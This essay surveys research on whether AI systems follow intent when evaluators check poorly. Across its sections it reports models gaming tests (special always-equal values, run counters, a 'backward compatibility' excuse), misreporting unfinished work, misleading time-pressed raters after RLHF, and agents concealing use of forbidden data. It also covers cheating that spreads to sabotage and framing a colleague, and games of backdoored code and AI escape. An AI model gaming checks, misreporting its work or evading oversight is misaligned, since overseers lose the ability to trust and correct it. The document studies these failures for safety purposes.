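Evaluators can count only the failures that someone detects. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its AI system leaves something important out of the summaries it writes for doctors. The hospital could count complaints, but these would cover only the omissions that somebody noticed. A low number might mean that the summaries are good, or that the doctors are too busy to check them.

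Researchers can get around this by choosing a task with a known right answer, withholding the answer from the evaluators, and letting them judge the system's work as they normally would. The researchers then compare these judgements with the answer. At the hospital, one doctor could spend a week reading fifty complete records and listing what each summary should mention. Her colleagues would see only the summaries and say which ones they trusted.

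The idea comes from sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Sandwiching places an AI system between people who know less about a task than it does and people who know more. For example, a chatbot might give better medical advice than most people but worse advice than a doctor. The less expert group tries to get good work out of the system without the experts' help, and the experts then judge whether the group succeeded. Cotra wanted ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, but the arrangement also shows how often supervision fails.

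Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In one task, people had to answer questions about a long story before a timer ran out, with help from an unreliable chatbot. The instructions suggested asking the chatbot for quotations and searching the story to check that they were real. They also warned that the chatbot was very reluctant to contradict itself, so resetting it could help. People who used the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a first proof of concept for sandwiching.

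So weak evaluators aren't helpless. But Bowman's participants were questioning a fixed chatbot, whereas a system rewarded during training according to people's judgements may learn to exploit the weaknesses in those judgements. A commenter on Cotra's proposal thought this was by far the most likely way for it to fail, with people getting something that looked good to them but wasn't.

Even when evaluators accept bad work, the system may have been unable to do better. If so, making it more capable should fix the problem. To show that a system disregarded what people wanted, a study needs evidence that the system could have done the task properly, as the Codex paper's criteria require.

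### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They used two fairly small language models, one for reading and one for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Most passages would take an adult about 15 minutes to read, but the raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues already knew the right answer because several people had answered each question with no time limit. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write their own tests. The researchers had a much fuller set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

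For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One predicted how people with no time limit had judged arguments for particular answers. The other predicted the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

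Raters then judged answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
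| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but raters approved them more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their errors also rose by more than their approvals, so they must have rejected more right answers and accepted more wrong ones.

The trained reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments. The programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the student had written.

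The checking failed here mainly because evaluators had three minutes to check a passage that takes fifteen minutes to read. People often rely on an assistant because they don't have time to read something themselves, so such short checks are realistic even if nobody should rely on them. The first reward model also learned from people who could take as long as they liked.

The study doesn't rule out that the models were too weak to get more answers right. To test this for programming, one could reward a second copy of the model for passing all the tests and see whether it solved more problems. But a lack of ability can't explain why training made the same model's wrong answers more convincing, which no user would want.

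It is also unclear whether the models had any information that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception inside a model. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on these models. The models may have been making honest mistakes and arguing for them well, which would leave no deception to detect. Or the method may not work on deception that arises by accident.

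OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seems to have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

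Inability is a poor explanation for the flattery, because the version that OpenAI restored was noticeably less flattering. The ratings failed as a check because people gave them straight after reading a response. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and he won't find out the plan was bad until he has spent his savings. Customers did notice the flattery, as the release claim would predict, but only after the release, and partly because it was so crude.

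### Code that passes its tests

Fatigue and flattery don't affect automatic tests, but the tests check only what somebody thought to include. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much they miss. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, called a pull request or PR, and passes if the changed code passes the project's tests. Normally, the project's maintainers would also review the change and decide whether to accept it.

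METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who had written each one. It also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

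On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 points lower than their score on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke something elsewhere in the program, and others didn't properly fix the original problem.

In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. These tasks were much larger, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

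Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well. METR assumed that maintainers would turn down any change that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. If such cases were much more common, the models' work would be better than METR's adjusted figures suggest.

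METR says its results don't show a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. The study also doesn't show that the models disregarded anyone's intent, because they may not have known about standards that a project's maintainers take for granted. One could test whether the models have the capability by giving them the written standards and a round of comments. If their acceptance rate then rose to the human level, the capability would have been latent in the original study.

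It is unclear whether the gap is changing. Maintainers' acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark rules out inability much more convincingly, because a model that cheated on it could instead have followed the instructions and let the altered test fail, as the researchers wanted.

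Some of the cheating took considerable skill. One test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text at once. GPT-5 passed it by creating a type of value that counts as equal to any text. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the program would give different answers the first and second times it ran. Neither model edited the tests, so both literally followed an instruction to leave them alone.

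Among the larger software tasks, models cheated more often on the altered versions of easier problems, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they cheated mainly when problems were too hard for them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the software before it can cheat, which takes longer when the problem is hard. The more capable models also tended to cheat more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

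A model might still cheat because it has misunderstood what the user wants. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to make some software stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the software to prefer that setting. The model did what the test required and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", meaning that old programs would still work. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model that was checking for cheating, accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 made up an excuse or was confused about the task.

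Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the cheating as a whole. The models had instructions to stop and report faulty tests, and GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could end the task by handing it to a person. A model that thought the test was correct would have had little reason to use that option. The result suggests that the models could recognise faulty tests but usually tried to pass them anyway when they had no easy way to hand over the task.

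METR's tests of o3 in 2025 support the same conclusion, since o3 could identify its plan as going against the user's wishes. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted METR's setting and several others to compare five models, and also found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a newer model doesn't necessarily cheat more. However, a language model decided what counted as cheating in that comparison, and it may have missed cases like the one about backward compatibility.

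Developers can prevent some of this cheating by restricting what a model can access. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved the models' honest performance but stopped only cheating by editing them. Giving the models several attempts, with feedback after each one, raised their average success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and their cheating rate on one set of altered tasks from 33% to 38%.

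### Research that its own field rejected

Whether research is any good is a much broader question than whether code passes a test. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers, gave each to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review its work. These reviewers were unusually well informed because they had spent months on the same question, and the agent couldn't look up their findings because they weren't yet public.

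One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly everything that broke. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 11 collaborators for predictions, and 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly chosen data, confusing writing and conclusions that didn't follow. For example, one agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

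The agents' own reviewer, a second copy of the model that could see only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running better experiments. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

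Inability is a good explanation for much of this. Judging which experiments are worth running is hard, and a system can recognise a weak paper without being able to write a strong one. Kirgis and colleagues also looked through the agents' records and code and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents gave up their more exciting claims when experiments didn't support them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had complicated METR's measurements, failed in much the same ways.

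It is harder to believe that the agents couldn't follow the simpler instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and an agent that can debug a cluster of rented computers can presumably shorten a paper by a page. After trial runs in which agents had rushed, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had done enough. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

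But an agent that could follow an instruction may have lost track of it, as models do when a prompt contains many instructions. The agents also had little to gain by exceeding the page limit. Settling early on a negative result is more suspicious, because it is a quick way to finish a paper. Some collaborators thought it resembled reward hacking, though Kirgis and colleagues used a narrower definition. The study can't settle this because it shows what the agents did but not what earlier training had rewarded.

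The study is also very small, with two papers and five runs, including the trials. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, this seems unlikely to explain such low scores, especially since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks failures of this kind are common and not mainly innocent. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often skipped the trickier parts of a large task, said they had finished and played down any problems. They did this mostly on difficult work or work that a program couldn't easily check.

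He once asked a model to convert some software to a different way of running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the software using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. The model said it had kept the old versions for backward compatibility, the same excuse that had fooled Zhong and colleagues' AI monitor. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done.

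When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. So the model was able to tell that the work was incomplete. But like o3's answers to METR, these answers don't show that the model had this in mind when it reported success. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he isn't sure how much of the fault lies in the model's aims and how much in its abilities.

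Two of his observations help a little. Prompts and extra checks that he designed for particular problems fixed about 80% of one problem and about half of another, so inability was not the whole cause. But Opus 4.6 also looked more conscientious than Opus 4.5 because it left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and he thinks this was mostly due to a technical improvement that let it handle much longer text before running out of room.

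Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete, and that the models picked up habits that earned this reward. He doesn't think they were plotting anything. His explanation would fit the development claim as Garfinkel describes it, with abilities and goals forming together, except that the goal here is to appear successful. But Greenblatt bases his guess on the models' behavior and has no direct evidence about how Anthropic trained them.

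His evidence has other weaknesses, most of which he points out. He was pushing the models to their limits, often leaving them to work alone for long periods, and he expects people who use them for routine programming to see much less of this. He also gives impressions and anecdotes with few counts, which matters because someone who uses an assistant every day will remember an afternoon it wasted more clearly than the many small jobs it did properly.

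An employee of an AI company who sometimes describes current systems as "pretty aligned" criticized *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The employee praised the post and didn't dispute any of its particular claims, but thought its overall mood missed something. So the disagreement may be less about how the models behave than about how worrying that behavior is.

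Greenblatt expects the problem to become less visible. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks about as demanding for the models of that time, and a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. Companies have commercial reasons to fix it, because customers eventually notice unfinished work. But he thinks something similar is very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about them. The first prediction will be fairly easy to test, but this one will be much harder because the work itself is so hard to check.

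A study that Redwood Research published in November 2026 suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol and some other models cheat because it increases their score. If that is right, inability isn't the main reason those models cheat, though a model could still be more likely to cheat for a higher score when it can't do the work.

### When nobody has the answer

Most of the failures in these studies were discovered, as the break-in at Hugging Face was. Wen and colleagues had the right answers, the maintainers knew their own projects, and Greenblatt eventually tried to use the computers that the model had reported as ready. In these studies, the people who reward or accept work check it badly but somebody else can check it well, so the studies don't directly show what happens when nobody can.

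*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about work of that second kind. It describes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is measuring whether a very advanced AI system is safe to trust. Researchers can't put the system in charge of something dangerous and wait to see whether it does harm, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty, and hope that the result indicates whether the system is safe. Another example is deciding which lines of research to fund. Sandwiching doesn't work well for such tasks because researchers have no group of experts whose answers they can trust.

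Researchers can still compare a system's work on tasks that are easier and harder to check. According to a post that Redwood Research published in November 2026, OpenAI has observed that its model Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that make AI more capable. We would expect this if training had improved the work that developers can score most easily. But safety tasks might be harder, or developers might have given the model less practice at them. OpenAI must also have had some way of judging the safety work to notice that it was worse.

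## Whether intent-following carries over to unchecked work

Even if developers can reward only what they can check, the systems they train may do unchecked work well. A driver who learned to stop at red lights with an instructor usually still stops when no one is watching. If training gives AI systems similar habits, evaluators don't need to check everything. AI might also help evaluators check more, and buyers who want work they can trust might pay for the extra checking.

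### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much a model can learn from a teacher that knows less than it does. They trained a small OpenAI model on right answers, then used it to label new questions, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on these labels, and another copy of the larger model on right answers to find out how well it could do. The share of the performance gap that the badly taught student recovered is

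(student's score − teacher's score) / (well-taught copy's score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the well-taught copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as good as GPT-2, a far weaker model. When the teacher was weakest relative to the student, Burns and colleagues raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% by reinforcing the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% with teachers closer to their own level.

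The results were worst on the task closest to judging intent, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there, and almost never more than 20%.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models correct answers only to easy questions, then tested them on hard ones. Easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave over no examples. One model did almost as well on college problems after seeing third-grade examples as after seeing college ones. This is useful because easy questions are cheaper to label and people make fewer mistakes labeling them. However, the benefit may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large enough.

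Later work found a similar limit and some ways to improve on the early results. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image recognition, students recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap as their teachers got weaker relative to them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on data that differed from their training data. On one dataset, students recovered 11% to 50% of the gap with the basic method, depending on the models, and 54% to 86% with a newer method.

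These experiments are encouraging, but they are mainly about ability. Burns and colleagues think a weak teacher can succeed because the student already knows much of what it needs, so the teacher only has to draw it out. Their teachers also made honest mistakes, which the larger students copied less often than the smaller ones did. A shortcut that fools an evaluator is different, because it may be easy to learn and can earn a reward every time. Burns and colleagues also saw students of much weaker teachers improve at first and then get worse as they picked up the teacher's errors. The students' original training data included a lot of human writing about questions like the ones in these experiments, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to recover. A model that knows something no person has written down might be harder to teach this way.

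### The spread of learned cheating

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims, and cooperate with malicious people (described in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Of these behaviors, the programming tasks had rewarded only the cheating.

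Anthropic's researchers prevented most of the wider misconduct by changing the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable, though the models still learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, is a little like teaching someone to bluff in poker, which need not make them a liar because the rules allow bluffing.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3. They adapted Zhong and colleagues' benchmark to make 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. They then tested the model for misconduct in other scenarios. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. But with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", misconduct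 stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

They also tried to prepare the model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that had never read the documents, with average misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

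Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found that open models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One small model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, while a much larger model hardly changed in a different version of the experiment. In another experiment, where the prompts gave no hints about cheating, cheating spread to unfamiliar programming tasks but hardly any further.

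The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, the technique reduced wider misconduct in three small models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but a comment on their post pointed out that their models misbehaved too rarely for the result to show much either way.

These findings give some support to the view that good behaviour will generalise. If bad habits can spread beyond the tasks where models learned them, good ones may too. The effect of changing the instructions also suggests that models learn something from whether their behaviour was allowed. If so, obedience learned on well-checked tasks might spread to badly checked ones. But the badly checked tasks would still reward shortcuts, which could spread to the well-checked ones. It is hard to predict which effect would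 be stronger. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), training shapes behaviour fairly reliably in familiar cases, but researchers have repeatedly misjudged what models would do in unfamiliar ones.

### What would show that a habit carries over

A model that behaves well on standard tests can still behave badly in situations they don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to fish. When a user said they were bored and on a fishing trip, rather than bored and on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

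The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Harmful answers almost disappeared from the usual tests. But when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Inoculation prompting could leave a similar weakness. A prompt that resembled the one used in training sometimes brought the bad behaviour back, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. This happened less when models trained on their own responses, as they do in reinforcement learning.

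Testers should therefore include situations that resemble the worst-checked parts of a model's training. They could also compare two copies of the same model to find out whether good habits carry over. Suppose developers train both to keep accounts, rewarding one copy whenever its totals look right and the other only if a full inspection shows that it read every receipt. Researchers then give both copies a different job, such as checking the sources in a long history book. They let each copy believe that nobody will look at how it worked, but keep a complete record. If the second copy invents fewer checks than the first, even though inventing them would save it effort, its habit has carried over to work it believes nobody will inspect.

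The researchers would also have to confirm that both copies could do the new job honestly. Otherwise, the second copy might just be better at research. They could then try jobs less and less like accounting to see how far the habit extends, since the benefits of good teaching seem to shrink as the new job becomes less like the one taught.

Even this experiment covers only work that somebody can check. Trusting a model with work that nobody can check means extrapolating, as people also do with each other. A bank may give a clerk the keys to the vault because she never stole from the till. But the bank knows much more about how people respond to temptation than researchers know about how habits carry over in AI models. Some researchers are trying to teach models to carry intended behavior over to unchecked work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples according to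 how they were evaluated, so that a model might learn how to behave under better evaluation than it has had. Its two experiments are deliberately small and offer only initial evidence.

### Critics and debates

Evaluators may not have to rely on habits if AI can help them check. An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work, which can help a weaker judge because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. If a critic tells a doctor that a summary omits an allergy recorded on page 143, she can check that page in a minute. People can also get useful help from a system they don't trust, as *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found with an unreliable chatbot. But critics have had mixed success so far, including the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study and the models that searched Zhong and colleagues' records for cheating.

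In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. This should favor the honest side if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read it, compared with 60% without one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that if a weaker judge can assess a stronger system accurately, its verdicts can also help train that system. But the judge has to stay accurate as the system improves.

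Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets harder as this gap widens. They had language models play four games, with one side trying to deceive and the other trying to catch it. They gave each model an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, for each role it played. An overseer rated *G* in a game should beat a deceiver rated *H* with probability

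1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower would therefore win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating. The table gives their estimates for a deceiver 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
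|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates also assume the most favourable number of steps in a chain of overseers, where a weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. A chain can help, but only if every step succeeds. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time. In general, the chance of success falls as the capability gap between the overseer and the model being overseen grows.

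Some details are more encouraging. Stronger models were better at judging debates on one set of questions, but stronger debaters were no better at winning. When models hid harmful changes in code, stronger ones succeeded more often mainly because their altered programs worked, not because the changes were harder to notice.

The percentages depend on lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to results from simple games, and on models they told to deceive. These figures are more useful for comparing the games than for predicting how often oversight will fail in practice. A system that has picked up a few bad habits may also be easier to catch than one trying to deceive its overseer.

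### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, AI has already made more work checkable. As recently as February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. Mathematicians can instead write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check that every step follows, but few do because translating an ordinary proof can take far longer than writing it.

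OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The model that produced these results also wrote a Lean version of each argument, according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This is a strong case for people who think competence and following intent go together, because the ability that produced the proofs also made them easier to check.

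Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many others it had tried without success. Machine checking removes much of the doubt an ordinary reader would have about the successes if the failure rate were high, because a formal proof is just as sound even if the model failed on a hundred other problems first.

But mathematics is still only partly checked. OpenAI's larger release in October 2026 included both formally verified results and unverified ones that OpenAI said might contain errors.

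A proof checker also confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone left "positive" out of the formal statement, a model could disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would accept the disproof, but it would be useless to anyone interested in Fermat's theorem.

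Mathematicians also want things that no formal statement includes. Scientific American reported that experts complained that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean couldn't have caught this, because missing citations don't make a proof invalid. The experts noticed within days because they knew the literature.

Outside mathematics, formal checking can help most where people can state exactly what they want. A programmer can sometimes prove that software always sorts a list correctly, but a council can't give a proof checker an exact definition of a pleasant neighbourhood.

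### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems that can do alignment research might help train more obedient systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the results to propose better ones. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. A separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

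The best-scoring method for each failure also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods mostly worked in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to suggest a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it a little.

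When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Varied checks may therefore help good behaviour carry over to tests outside training, presumably because a trick that works on one benchmark is unlikely to work on several different ones. Chen and colleagues still detected attempts to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, and excluded those attempts. In some, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, or concealed that it had used forbidden data.

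Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can confirm the answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automated research on such problems could go badly even if no system sabotages it and a solution exists. The results might look convincing but contain a systematic mistake that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a system. A benchmark score can't rule this out if the mistake is in the researchers' idea of what to measure.

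### What buyers will pay for

Better checking costs money, and people who trust the market expect buyers to pay for it. This has worked before. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes made small errors in division. Most owners would never have noticed, but after the fault became public, Intel offered replacements and took a $475 million charge. It later used mathematical proof much more to check its designs.

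The incentive was strong because customers could confirm the fault, knew who was responsible and cared about the result. AI companies face a similar incentive when they sell programming assistants to banks. A bank loses its own money if its payment system fails, and it can afford to test several assistants before choosing one. It can also demand a record of everything an assistant did, or refuse to pay for work that fails an independent review. An AI company that made such reviews cheaper would have an advantage over its rivals.

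Buyers have less influence when they can't tell better checking from a reassuring label, which is the usual problem with credence goods. A patient choosing between two clinics may prefer the one that advertises "AI-verified" records, but she can't tell whether anyone verified them. Large buyers can sometimes solve this for small ones. A health insurer, for instance, could audit the records and publish the results.

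Some buyers don't want an accurate check. A property developer who needs a report saying that a new estate won't cause floods might prefer an assistant that finds a favourable assumption. The people downstream would pay for a better report, but they aren't the customers. Demand from such buyers can make checking worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors wanted honest ratings of mortgage bonds, but the banks selling the bonds chose and paid the rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

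Demand also doesn't guarantee that a method exists. People would pay a great deal to know the date of the next big earthquake in Tokyo, but nobody can tell them. Similarly, nobody can give a council the proof it wants that residents will like a new district.

A company that uses its own model for safety research has mixed incentives. It would suffer if it relied on a false result, so it has a reason to pay for careful checks. But it may have to delay a profitable product while it waits for them, and if the checks find a problem, the delay will be longer.
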